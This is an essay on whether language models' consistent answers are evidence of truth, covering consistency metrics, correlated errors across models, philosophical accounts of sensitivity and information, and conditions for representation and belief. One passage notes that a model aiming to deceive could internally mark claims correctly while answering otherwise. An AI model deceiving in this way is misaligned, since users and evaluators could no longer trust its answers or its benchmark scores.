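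For Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy detected errors that varied across samples with an AUROC of 0.88 and self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.46. Across four models and two question sets, its AUROC on self-consistent errors was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is no better than guessing. The definitions almost guarantee this result, since Tan and colleagues selected errors on which all the samples agreed and semantic entropy measures only whether samples agree. But asking Llama whether its answer was true also worked less well on these errors, with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 on the errors that varied.

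### From consistency to dependence on the truth

Someone who trusts a model because its answers are consistent seems to be relying on an argument like this one:

1. The model's answers about the bridges agree across negations, rewordings, implications and repeated samples.
2. Answers that agree in this way come from something stable in the model, and the model does not make them up afresh each time.
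3. Whatever is stable in the model would have been different if the bridges had been different.
4. So the model's answers depend on the truth about the bridges.

Testers can check whether a model's answers agree, but only on the questions they think to ask. For most models, it is plausible that this agreement reflects something stable. An exception is a program that computes its probability for "closed" by subtracting its probability for "open" from 1, so that the two always sum to 1 whatever it gives for "open".

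It is much harder to show that whatever is stable in a model is connected to the actual bridges. Suppose we train one model on accurate reports about 100 bridges and another on reports by a novelist who has never been to the region but never contradicts herself. Both models will reject the negation of whatever they accept, give the same answer to a reworded question, draw the same kinds of inference and have a semantic entropy of zero. We cannot distinguish them by testing only how their answers relate to one another. All 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the bridges "open" or "closed" are free of contradiction, and only one is right.

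Bertrand Russell made a similar objection to coherence theories of truth early in the twentieth century. He argued that if a belief is true because it belongs to a coherent system, we need a reason to think there is only one such system. A novelist with enough imagination could invent a past for the world that fitted everything we now know and still differed from the real past. In another of his examples, the false claim that Bishop Stubbs died on the gallows could also belong to a coherent system.

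Russell objected to defining truth as consistency. People who check a language model for consistency can reply that they treat it only as evidence of truth. They can add that nobody has filled the web with careful fiction about bridges, and that most reports about bridges come from people who had some reason to get them right. This reply is fair, but to link the model's statements to actual bridges, it relies on information about where the training text came from, which the model's consistency does not supply.

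Ordinary fiction, like invented examples, shows that a model's answers can be consistent without depending on facts about the world. In every sample, a model trained on the Sherlock Holmes stories will answer that Holmes lives in Baker Street, and therefore in London, and that he does not live in Oxford. These answers depend on what Arthur Conan Doyle wrote, not on where any detective lived.

### Why agreement can be evidence

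SelfCheckGPT worked on GPT-3's passages, so agreement must carry some information about truth in practice. In 1946, the philosopher C. I. Lewis offered an explanation of why agreement can be evidence of truth, using the example of witnesses. If several witnesses who are not very reliable tell the same detailed story without having talked to each other, the best explanation is usually that the story is true.

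Suppose we think it equally likely that a bridge is open or closed, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that it is open. The probability that it is open is now 80%. A second witness, equally reliable and independent of the first, says the same. The probability becomes

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 94%.

If the second witness copied the first, she would have agreed whether the bridge was open or closed, so the probability stays at 80%. If there is a 50% chance that she copied and a 50% chance that she looked for herself, the probability rises to about 86%.

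Agreement is stronger evidence of truth when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose one of 101 people committed a theft, all equally likely in advance. Each of two independent witnesses names the culprit half the time and otherwise picks one of the other 100 people at random. A person named by one witness has a 50% chance of being the thief, but if both witnesses name the same person, the chance rises to about 99%, because two mistaken witnesses would rarely pick the same name. This may be part of why SelfCheckGPT did well on biographies, where an invented birthplace or employer could be almost anything.

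Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Erik Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), later specified more exactly when agreement or coherence among reports makes them more probable. The reports must be independent, meaning that once we know the facts, we learn nothing more from one report about what the others will be. Each must also have some credibility of its own. If both witnesses had been right only 50% of the time about the bridge, their agreement would have left the probability at 50%. Bovens, Hartmann and Olsson also showed that, even under favourable conditions, no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

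### How independent the samples are

The samples in SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy all come from one model with one set of weights, and only the random choices differ. Drawing more samples therefore gives a more precise estimate of how likely the model is to give each answer, but it does not add an independent source. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) draws a similar distinction between uncertainty within a given model, which semantic entropy measures, and uncertainty about the model itself, which is very hard to estimate for models with billions of weights.

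A model's consistent answers may still derive from independent observers. If twenty reporters each visited a bridge and wrote that it was open, a model trained on their reports will probably output "open" in every sample. Its consistency is then a sign that the reporters agreed, which is good evidence that the bridge was open. But if one reporter visited and nineteen websites copied her, the model's answers may be just as consistent. We would have to study the training text to tell which happened.

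Different models train on overlapping text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

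Some of this agreement need not come from shared training. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, to people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key would also raise the measured agreement, because two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as agreeing on an error. This would happen most often with accurate models.

Other recent tests support the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The weaker models' votes also contribute to that gap, so it does not measure only the correlation between the models' errors.

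*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. If the three models were equally accurate, averaging their forecasts would improve accuracy about as much as averaging those of 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2 independent forecasters. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen pushes every sensible forecaster's error in the same direction.

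Tan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, but they measured overlap differently. Only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors of a larger Llama model, a difference they used to improve error detection. They counted all of the Qwen model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the Llama model got right, whereas Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer by the number where at least one is wrong.

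To see how far these measures can differ, suppose two models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 20 wrong. Both are wrong on 10 of the questions, and on 6 of those they give the same wrong answer.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, out of questions both get wrong | 6/10 = 60% |
| Same wrong answer, out of the first model's errors | 6/20 = 30% |
| Same wrong answer, out of questions at least one gets wrong | 6/30 = 20% |
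| Right answer, out of questions on which the models agree | 70/76 ≈ 92% |

The bottom row matters most to a user. Each model is right 80% of the time, but when they agree they are right 92% of the time. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, the figure would be 98%. Agreement between such models would therefore be evidence that an answer is right, but weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of models with independent errors.

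### Davidson's argument that most beliefs are true

Donald Davidson argued for a much stronger connection between coherence and truth in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983). He held that most of a person's beliefs must be true, so a belief's coherence with the rest is a reason to accept it.

Davidson's argument concerns how beliefs get their content. If a speaker of an unknown language accepts a certain sentence when it is raining and rejects it when it is dry, an interpreter will take the sentence to mean that it is raining. She works out what the speaker believes from what usually causes the speaker to believe it, so she will interpret most of the speaker's simple beliefs as true. Davidson thought that a belief's content is only what a fully informed interpreter could discover. An interpreter who knew everything would use the same method and find the speaker mostly right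 by her own standards, which are correct.

If this applied to language models, the answers in a large, coherent set could not all be like the novelist's reports. But critics doubt that the argument works even for people. One objection is that the all-knowing interpreter is imaginary, and it is unclear how what she would conclude makes our actual beliefs true. Another is that the method makes truth too easy. If a computer had fed someone all her experiences since birth, the usual causes of her beliefs would be states of the computer. Her beliefs might then be mostly true, but they would be about the computer. Similarly, an interpreter might decide that a language model's answers are mostly true of its training text.

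Davidson's conclusion also covers only beliefs, so we would need to know that the model has some. On the behaviourist view that Ward and colleagues adopt from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked. Both bridge models answer consistently, so by this standard both have beliefs about bridges. Ward and colleagues accept that answers to questions are a narrow basis for attributing beliefs, and that a model might be less consistent in other settings.

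Even if we grant all this, Davidson's conclusion is too general to support a benchmark score. A model could correctly believe that bridges cross water, that cars drive over them, that a closed bridge blocks traffic, and thousands of similar things. Its answers about bridge 17 might be about a bridge only because it has those beliefs. Most of its beliefs would then be true, even if all its answers about which bridges are open came from the novelist.

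### Whether models ought to be consistent

Hofweber and colleagues ask whether inconsistency is a fault in a language model at all. Standards of rationality apply to people, who form beliefs about a world that contains no contradictions, but not to a toaster, which is neither rational nor irrational. A pre-trained model learns from text, which contains many contradictions. If half of the text on a subject contradicts the other half, a model that reproduces both halves is doing what its training rewarded.

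Hofweber and colleagues argue that this changes when developers train a model to be truthful. Such training can make the model's internal states defective when they are false, as beliefs are and daydreams are not. Since contradictory answers cannot both be true, the model then has to be consistent to meet this standard. The researchers think that training on human ratings can have this effect, though they note that raters may reward only what the raters themselves believe. Their argument assumes that the model's states represent something, so it cannot show that they do.

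A result that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998 links the consistency of probabilities to their accuracy. It uses the Brier score, which measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between credences and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. Changing these to 0.55 and 0.45 makes them sum to 1 and lowers the score whether the claim is true or false.

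| Credences in the claim and its negation | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 (incoherent) | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 (coherent) | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 (coherent) | 1.805 | 0.005 |

Joyce proved that incoherent credences can always be improved in this way, so anyone who wants accurate credences has a reason to make them coherent. But coherence does not make a system trustworthy. If the claim is true, the coherent credences in the bottom row are much less accurate than the incoherent pair.

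### What inconsistency shows

If a model accepts both a claim and its negation, or rejects both, we know without an answer key that one of the two answers is wrong. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B, judged by its first-token probabilities, answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs and "yes" to both in 4. At least 200 of its 960 answers were therefore wrong, so its accuracy was at most 79%. The same calculation gives a maximum of 97% for Jev.

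Inconsistency is also evidence about how far a model's answers depend on the truth. If a model is asked ten times, a minute apart, whether a bridge is open, and its answers differ, something other than the bridge must have caused the difference, since the bridge did not change between samples. The answers may still depend partly on the truth. A model that says "open" seven times out of ten for open bridges and three times out of ten for closed ones is unreliable on any single try, but its answers do tend to follow the facts.

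Inconsistency is harder to interpret as evidence about the inside of a model. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers across samples as a sign that the model has no stable belief. That is one possible explanation, but the testing method can also be responsible. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model dated the launch of a television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. Their method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly reported a confabulation. Li and colleagues found that Qwen leaned towards "no" when they read its first token and towards "yes" when it wrote out its probabilities, so at least part of the inconsistency came from how they obtained the numbers.

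Contradictory training text may also make a model inconsistent. For example, Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one novel and in his leg in another, so a model that gives both answers may have learned both books correctly. Hofweber and colleagues point out that an inconsistent model may be failing to meet the standard of truth or meeting the standard of reproducing its training text, and that we cannot tell which with today's models. They suggest training models from scratch on text whose contradictions researchers control. They report that in early work of this kind, a model's probabilities seemed to follow the amount of contradiction in its training text.

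## Depending on the truth

A model trained on accurate reports about bridges and a model trained on a novelist's inventions can be equally consistent, but the first model's answers depend on the bridges. "Depend" has two meanings here, though, and in one of them the novelist's statements also depend on the bridges.

### Two meanings of "depends"

In one sense, the truth of a statement depends on how things are. "Bridge 17 is open" is true because bridge 17 is open, not the other way around. This holds for every true statement, however someone came to make it. If the novelist writes "Bridge 17 is open" and happens to be right, her statement is true for the same reason as an inspector's.

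In the other sense, what a person states depends on how things are. An inspector writes "open" because she sees cars crossing. She would have written "closed" if the barrier had been down, whereas the novelist would have written the same thing either way.

In *Truth without Dependence*, Trueman (2022) denies that truth depends on the world, at least for propositions. A proposition is what a person judges or believes, such as that snow is white. He considers two versions of the usual view. On the first, each true proposition is true because some object exists, which sounds wrong for the proposition that unicorns do not exist. On the second, the proposition that snow is white is true simply because snow is white.

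Trueman objects that both versions put propositions between people and the world. Sharon, for example, judges that snow is white and wonders how her judgment is connected to the world. If she answers that the world makes the proposition true, she has only made another judgment, about another proposition, and can ask the same question about that one. Trueman proposes instead that true propositions are facts and that the world is the totality of facts. "It is true that snow is white" then just means that snow is white, so there is no separate truth to depend on anything. He admits that his objection is not decisive.

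Trueman also accepts that judgments and beliefs depend on the world for their truth, and a statement that someone produces seems more like a judgment than a proposition. So even if he is right, "Bridge 17 is open" can depend on the bridge for its truth. But it would do so no matter who or what produced it, so we can learn nothing about how a model works from this kind of dependence and need the other kind for that.

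### Sensitivity

Nozick (1981) built an account of knowledge on the idea that a belief should follow the facts. Oxford Bibliographies (2020) gives a first version of it, on which a person knows that p if and only if:

1. p is true.
2. She believes that p.
3. If p were false, she would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, she would believe that p.

Philosophers call the third condition sensitivity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, a person's belief that p is sensitive if she would not still believe p by the same method in a situation where p is false but which is otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one. We can put a model's answer in place of the belief, which avoids having to decide whether models have beliefs. The answer "open" is sensitive if the model, asked in the same way, would not have given it had the bridge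 been closed.

Whether a model's answer is sensitive to the truth depends on what the answer is about. A bridge can close overnight while almost everything else stays the same, so the nearest situation in which bridge 17 is closed now is probably one in which it closed after training ended. The model would still answer "open", so its answer is not sensitive. By contrast, for someone else to have won an award in 2010, events that year would have had to go differently, and the announcement and the training text would then have named that person. A model with no live connection to the world can therefore give sensitive answers about the past.

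A belief can pass this test even if the method that produced it is unreliable. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, Mary has an unreliable thermometer that happens to give her true temperature, 38°C. If her temperature had been different, her son would have distracted her and she would have formed no belief about it. Her belief is therefore sensitive, even though the thermometer could easily have given her a wrong reading on another occasion. Cases like this led some philosophers to prefer a condition called safety, which requires that the person could not easily have been wrong.

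Researchers who say that a language model "knows" something usually apply a weaker standard. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) found in *Defining Knowledge* that many studies count a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". They adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models, but none includes sensitivity. They cite Nozick, but for the view that knowledge is justified true belief.

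### Carried information

Fred Dretske described dependence in terms of signals. In the definition that Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives, a signal carries the information that something is so if

P(it is so | the signal) = 1,

while the probability without the signal is less than 1. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel left only if its reading makes that certain. A signal cannot carry false information in this sense.

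The connection must also be lawful rather than coincidental. When your phone rings, the ringing carries the information that someone has dialled your number, but no information about a neighbour's phone, even if that phone happens to be ringing too.

Dretske demanded a probability of 1 because he thought that a perfect copy of a signal should carry whatever the original carries, and so should a copy of the copy. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, two links could each pass the test at 0.91, but the probability across both could fall to 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.83, which is below the threshold, so the information would be lost.

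Critics, including Suppes in *Probability and information*, found the demand too strict. Dretske replied to the worry that nothing is ever certain by saying that we always take some conditions for granted. When we ask what we can learn from a gauge's reading, we assume that its spring has not broken.

But this reply does not help with reports that are known to be wrong about one bridge in ten. On Dretske's definition, they do not carry the information that any particular bridge is open. We can clearly still learn something about the bridges from them, and communication theory can measure how much. That measure is an average over many signals, and as Dretske pointed out, it does not specify the content of any one of them.

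### From the bridges to the reports to the model

Suppose each bridge is equally likely to be open or closed. Reporters get 10% of the bridges wrong, whether open or closed. A model then learns from the reports but miscopies 10% of them, independently of the reporters' mistakes. It is right when both steps go well, and also when the two errors cancel out:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

Learning for certain whether such a bridge is open or closed provides one bit of information. If answers are wrong a share q of the time, equally often for open and closed bridges, each answer carries on average

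I = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits.

| | Share right | Information about each bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection without errors | 100% | 1 bit |
| Reports | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Model | 82% | 0.32 bits |

The model cannot carry more information about the bridges than the reports do, because processing the reports, however cleverly, adds no new information about the bridges. Someone who had the reports could produce answers as good as the model's without going near a bridge, by changing one report in ten at random. We could learn nothing about the bridges from her answers that we couldn't already learn from the reports.

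This limit applies to the training text as a whole, so a model can still be more accurate than any single report. If three reporters visit each bridge independently and each is right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. A model could also combine sources that no person has put together.

### Whether an indirect route rules out representation

People sometimes conclude from this picture that a text-trained model has no real connection with the world. *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure* (Bouyamourn, 2023) gives a formal argument that seems to support this conclusion. Training shows a model sentences but not which of them are true. If the training text and the prompt stay fixed, the model's output will be the same whichever sentences are true. For example, if the most probable continuation names the wrong winner of the 2020 US presidential election,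 the model will produce it.

Bouyamourn proves that this kind of training does not guarantee true output, even if every sentence in the training text is true, because a model can produce new sentences that differ in meaning from any it has learned.

The bridge model fits this result, since 18% of its answers are wrong. Its answers still depend on whether the bridges are open. Bouyamourn holds the text fixed while he varies the facts, but in practice the text varies with the facts. Given a report, the state of the bridge makes no further difference to the model's answer. Across all the bridges, however, the model answers "open" for 82% of the open ones and 18% of the closed ones.

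The same argument would imply that an inspector's report does not depend on the bridge she inspects. If we held fixed the light that reached her eyes, she would write the same report whether the bridge was open or closed. Bouyamourn suggests giving models sensors, and holds that a model could be factual if it learned accurately from them. But if we held the sensors' readings fixed, the model's output would not vary with the world either.

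Perception is indirect too. Nozick wrote that we know things "mediately", through intermediate links between a fact and our belief in it. Trueman notes that the view that people directly perceive only intermediaries, such as sense-data, has long been out of fashion. According to Dretske, we perceive the things our internal states carry information about, not those states themselves. A driver can see that he is almost out of fuel by looking at the pointer on a gauge. An indirect route therefore does not by itself rule out representing the world.

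Dretske thought that one of the links could be a statement. If someone tells you that a cup has coffee in it, her words can carry that information. A photograph of the cup would also show roughly how much coffee there was and what shape the cup had, which her statement leaves out. A model trained only on text receives what writers chose to record. This restricts what the model could represent about a bridge, but it does not show that the model represents nothing.

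### Inherited and live dependence

Unlike an inspector, who can look again, a trained model cannot go back for new text. In the hundred-bridge example, the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 70% when 20 bridges changed state. If equal numbers of open and closed bridges changed, each answer's information about the bridge's current state fell from 0.53 bits to about 0.12, though each answer still carried 0.53 bits about the bridge's state on the day of the report.

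Reynolds (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*. He calls an output answerable to its subject if a mismatch between the two can affect what a system produces, accepts or withdraws. The system includes the model and any records, tools, sensors or human reviewers that currently take part in the task. Live answerability requires a route by which a new mismatch can have this effect.

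Reynolds's "derivative answerability" comes through the training text, but it is narrower than inherited dependence. Besides the facts influencing the text, its writers must have checked it against the facts and corrected it, and the effects of those corrections must survive in the model. Reynolds contrasts this with propaganda, which can shape a model as strongly as measurements do, but which its writers revise to persuade people or to follow the party line.

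Propaganda could still depend on the truth. If a ministry reported every closed bridge as open and every open bridge as closed, its reports would always be false, but they would carry a full bit of information about each bridge. A model trained on them would repeat the false claims, and its outputs would also depend on which bridges were open.

Reynolds also asks whether a system can correct itself, which he calls corrective control. This requires five things, here applied to a system that answers questions about bridges:

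- Changes in the bridge reach the system.
- The system can detect a mismatch between its answer and the evidence.
- The evidence does not simply repeat the mistake that produced the answer.
- The mismatch is specific enough to guide a correction.
- The system can correct its answer in time.

A system can have live dependence without meeting all five requirements. The barrier switch wired to a printer is one example, because nothing detects the error if the switch jams. In Reynolds's example, a monitor compares a thermometer with a separate standard and raises a correct alert, but the people in charge ignore every alert. The system fails only the last requirement, but the readings stay wrong.

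Some training does more than compare text with text. Developers can run programs that a model writes and reward the ones that work, or reward proofs that a checking program accepts. During this training, a mistake leads to a change in the model, so the training process has corrective control over whatever the checker covers. The finished model keeps what it learned, but the checker no longer corrects it. Reynolds notes that a model that learned arithmetic this way still cannot determine whether today's figure is right.

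A user's correction is similarly limited. The model may fix the error for the rest of the conversation, but its weights do not change, so the next conversation starts without the correction unless something stores it.

Adding a search engine creates live dependence only if the search can find up-to-date pages. Reynolds predicts that each new route will help mainly with questions that need it, so searching medical guidelines would do little to help answer questions about a particular patient's current condition. He proposes experiments to test this but has not run them.

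### What a fixed benchmark can show

Reynolds points out that a benchmark record of right answers can be used to estimate a model's reliability, whereas answerability concerns what the model would have answered if the facts had been different. Bridge 17 was open on the day of the test and the model answered "open", but nobody can repeat that day with the bridge closed to see whether the answer would change.

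Testers can partly get around this by comparing bridges. If 50 bridges are open and 50 are closed, and the model correctly classifies 45 of each, its answers vary with the facts from one bridge to the next. Random guessing would get 90 or more right less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts, so something very likely connects the answers with the bridges.

This comparison requires the right answers to vary. In a region where 95% of bridges are open, a program that always prints "open" scores 95%, but its output carries no information about any bridge. A model that correctly classifies 90% of the open bridges and 90% of the closed ones scores 90%, but its answers carry about 0.12 bits of information per bridge. Accuracy therefore ranks the program above the model, even though only the model's answers depend on the truth. This problem affects SimpleQA less because its questions have many different answers.

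To draw a conclusion about bridge 17 itself, we also have to assume that if it had been closed, the model would have treated it like the other closed bridges. That may be reasonable if the same reporters visited all the bridges in the same way, but we can't learn from the score how people collected the reports.

A score also does not show how a model's answers depend on the facts. Even a model that has memorised a leaked answer key can give answers that depend on the truth. If the inspectors who compiled the key had found bridge 17 closed, the model would have memorised "closed". But its score gives no reason to trust it on bridges outside the key.

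A benchmark cannot distinguish inherited from live dependence on the truth if none of the facts it tests have changed since the model was trained. To tell them apart, testers have to change a fact themselves or wait for one to change.

### Truths that could not have been otherwise

Neither definition of dependence distinguishes a calculator's answer from a lucky guess, because mathematical truths could not have been otherwise. The product of 42 and 17 is 714 in every possible situation, so we cannot ask what a model would have answered if it were different. Nozick accepted that the sensitivity condition does not apply to such truths. Dretske limited his account of knowledge to facts that could have been otherwise. On his definition, no signal can carry the information that 42 × 17 = 714, because the probability of that fact was already 1 before the signal arrived.

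*Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* offers an account in Nozick's tradition that is meant to cover necessary truths. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard instead suggests varying the claim rather than the facts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. If she ends up believing the multiplication, her belief is true and could not have been false. She still does not know it, because the same method could easily have led her to believe the false division.

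The same idea works for language models. A model that has only stored "42 × 17 = 714" will probably fail on 43 × 17 and 42 × 18, while one that can multiply will answer 731 and 756. Testers can make up any number of new multiplications and check the answers with a calculator. Arithmetic is a hard case for the definitions, but it is easier to test than facts about bridges because testers don't have to wait for a fact to change.

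The limit on what a model can learn from text is also different for arithmetic. A product follows from the rules of multiplication, so a model that has learned the rules needs no further reports of products. Even if one multiplication in ten in its training text were wrong, it could in principle get them all right, including ones nobody has written down. Reynolds makes the related point that proofs and formal checking can correct mathematical statements without any perception of the world.

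Dependence on the truth is harder to test for a single famous theorem than for arithmetic. If a model correctly answers that the theorem is true, we can ask whether it would have answered differently had mathematicians found a mistake in the proof, but a different answer would show only that the model depends on the mathematicians. To test for more, we would have to see whether the model can check the proof itself, or tell sound proofs from faulty ones in similar cases.

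### Tree rings, a thermometer and an encyclopedia

Many things depend on the truth without representing anything in the sense that matters here. Where rain is scarce, trees usually grow narrower rings in dry years, so the rings carry information about past weather, just as tracks in the snow, in Dretske's example, carry information about the animals that left them. But trees do not use their rings as signs of past droughts, and a ring cannot misrepresent the weather.

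A thermometer's reading changes with the current temperature around it. Dretske's thermometer carried information about his room because it would not have read 72°F unless the room had been at that temperature, but it carried none about another room that happened to be just as warm. A thermometer can give a wrong reading, but only by the standard of the people who made it to measure temperature, and it does not use the reading for anything.

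An encyclopedia depends on the truth through its writers. It contains statements about millions of things and can be wrong about any of them, which makes it the closest of the three to a text-trained model. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald have compared language models to libraries, arguing that even a model's new text can get its meaning from the human writing in its training data. But an encyclopedia does not use its own statements. If one entry gives a bridge's height and another gives the level of a flood, a reader has to work out whether the road is under water.

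## What representation requires beyond dependence

An encyclopedia's statements depend on the truth through its writers, but the encyclopedia does nothing with them. Several philosophers have tried to specify what else, beyond this dependence, a language model would need to represent the things it writes about. Some list conditions that its internal states must meet. Others hold that behaviour can settle whether it represents them, or that the inquiry should not start with representation.

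### Harding's three conditions

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. Herrmann and Levinstein summarise them:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
- Use: the model uses the pattern in the right way to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the pattern could, in principle, get the property wrong.

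Harding was thinking of grammatical properties, such as whether a subject is plural, but the conditions also apply to whether a bridge is open. By the information condition, the states of a model trained on the novelist's invented reports don't represent which bridges are open, because those states would be the same if different bridges were open.

The use condition excludes information that the model contains but doesn't use. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein use a board game to explain how a probe could hide this problem. Suppose a model's activations contain only a copy of the bridge reports it has just read. A powerful probe could recover the reports and correctly compute whether an ambulance can reach the hospital, even though the model had never computed a route.

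The misrepresentation condition excludes tree rings and anything else that carries information only in Dretske's strict sense.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes two of these conditions. One objection is that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A model that has stored the word "open" for bridge 17 may use it to answer a question but not to plan a route, so by her conditions the stored word could represent the bridge in one task and not in the other. We could not then cite one representation to explain what a model does across many tasks. But any experiment tests a model on some task, so the evidence may support only a claim about that task.

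The other objection is to the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but *Representation in large language models* replies that neither explains anything alone. For example, a driver who wrongly thinks a bridge is closed may take a detour and arrive early because the bridge was jammed. The reply seems right, but the requirement still matters for factuality, because if no state of a model could be wrong about bridge 17, a false answer could never come from a mistake about the bridge.

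Very simple devices seem to meet all three conditions. The barrier switch carries information about the bridge, the printer wired to it uses that information, and the printer's output is wrong when the switch jams. We could accept that representation is common and often trivial, or we could require more. Herrmann and Levinstein require more because they are looking for a state that works like a belief.

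### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to generate text. They set four standards for such a state: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the marks are mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to be right, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training text. A model trained on the novelist's reports might meet that standard while being wrong about most bridges. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains success, but they allow that reasonableness may suit models trained on specially made text. Failing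 the accuracy standard therefore doesn't prove that a model represents nothing.

Passing an accuracy test doesn't prove much about what a model's internal state represents. Researchers can only test accuracy on settled, unambiguous claims, and for those claims many other properties coincide with truth. The state might indicate what most Westerners believe, or what is both true and easy to check online. Suppose reports on 100 bridges agree with an accurate inspector about 90 of them, and researchers test a model only on those 90. A state that indicates what the reports say will match the truth every time. It would fail on the other ten bridges, but the test leaves them out. Benchmark builders who drop disputed questions lose evidence in the same way.

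Coherence means that the marks are consistent, stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "Bridge 17 and bridge 18 are both open". Researchers can test for coherence without an answer key, as they can with other kinds of consistency.

Requiring coherence rules out some properties that requiring accuracy does not. If 60 people out of 100 believe that bridge 17 is open and 60 believe that bridge 18 is open, as few as 20 may believe both. A state that tracked majority opinion would then count each claim as true but not their conjunction, which is incoherent.

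But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a state could also mark what is true in some other possible world. Such a state would be coherent, and if that world differed from ours only in matters that nobody had checked, the state would also be accurate on every available test, so accuracy and coherence together are not enough.

Uniformity means that the model encodes truth in the same way whether a sentence is about cities, numbers or job applicants. If it does, researchers can learn to detect this encoding on subjects where they know the answers, then use it on subjects where they don't. Herrmann and Levinstein call this standard pragmatic. They accept that a model that tracked truth differently in every domain would have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would struggle to find them. Early results from probes gave weak evidence that models track truth differently even between closely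 related kinds of sentence.

A model uses the marks when they affect what it writes in the way beliefs should. In one of the paper's imagined examples, a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then change its activations so that "Umbrellas help keep people dry" carries the mark for a false sentence. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the mark.

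Testing whether a model uses information about truth is harder than testing whether it uses grammatical information, because a model's beliefs do not determine what it says. A model that aimed to deceive would also do better with true beliefs. A model could therefore score low on a benchmark even if it internally marks most sentences correctly as true or false, because its answers may not reflect those marks.

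Herrmann and Levinstein do not list misrepresentation separately. Any state that can mark sentences as true can mark the wrong ones.

### Applying the two lists

The table applies both lists to a thermometer, an encyclopedia and the two models from the hundred-bridge example, one that only stores words from the reports and one that plans routes.

| | Thermometer | Encyclopedia | Model that stores words | Model that plans routes |
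|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harding's conditions** | | | | |
| Information | Yes, about the temperature around it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use | No | No, only readers use it | For answering questions, not for planning | Yes |
| Misrepresentation | Only by its makers' standard | Only by its writers' and readers' standard | Yes, if its states are about the bridges | Yes, if its states are about the bridges |
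| **Standards for belief** | | | | |
| Accuracy | High | High | 90% before the change | 90% before the change |
| Coherence | Too simple to test | Partial, since entries can conflict | For single bridges | For combinations of bridges too |
| Uniformity | One subject only | High | One subject only | One subject only |
| Use | No | No | Only to repeat a word | Yes |

The encyclopedia does better than we might expect. It marks sentences on every subject as true in the same way, by printing them.

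The two models differ when a task involves several bridges. A route over bridges 17 and 23 is passable only if both are open, and the second model has to combine its states to compute this.

### The argument from the training objective

Some critics think that a model trained to predict text could never meet these standards. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, wrote in 2022 that a basic language model doesn't really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Applied to truth, the argument is roughly this:

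1. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the next token.
2. It does not reward a model for tracking the truth.
3. So a trained model does not track the truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution is a reply to the last step. A model could learn to track the truth without being trained for that purpose, because tracking the truth could help it predict well. For example, Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model would predict the words in a physics textbook better if it had some grasp of physics.

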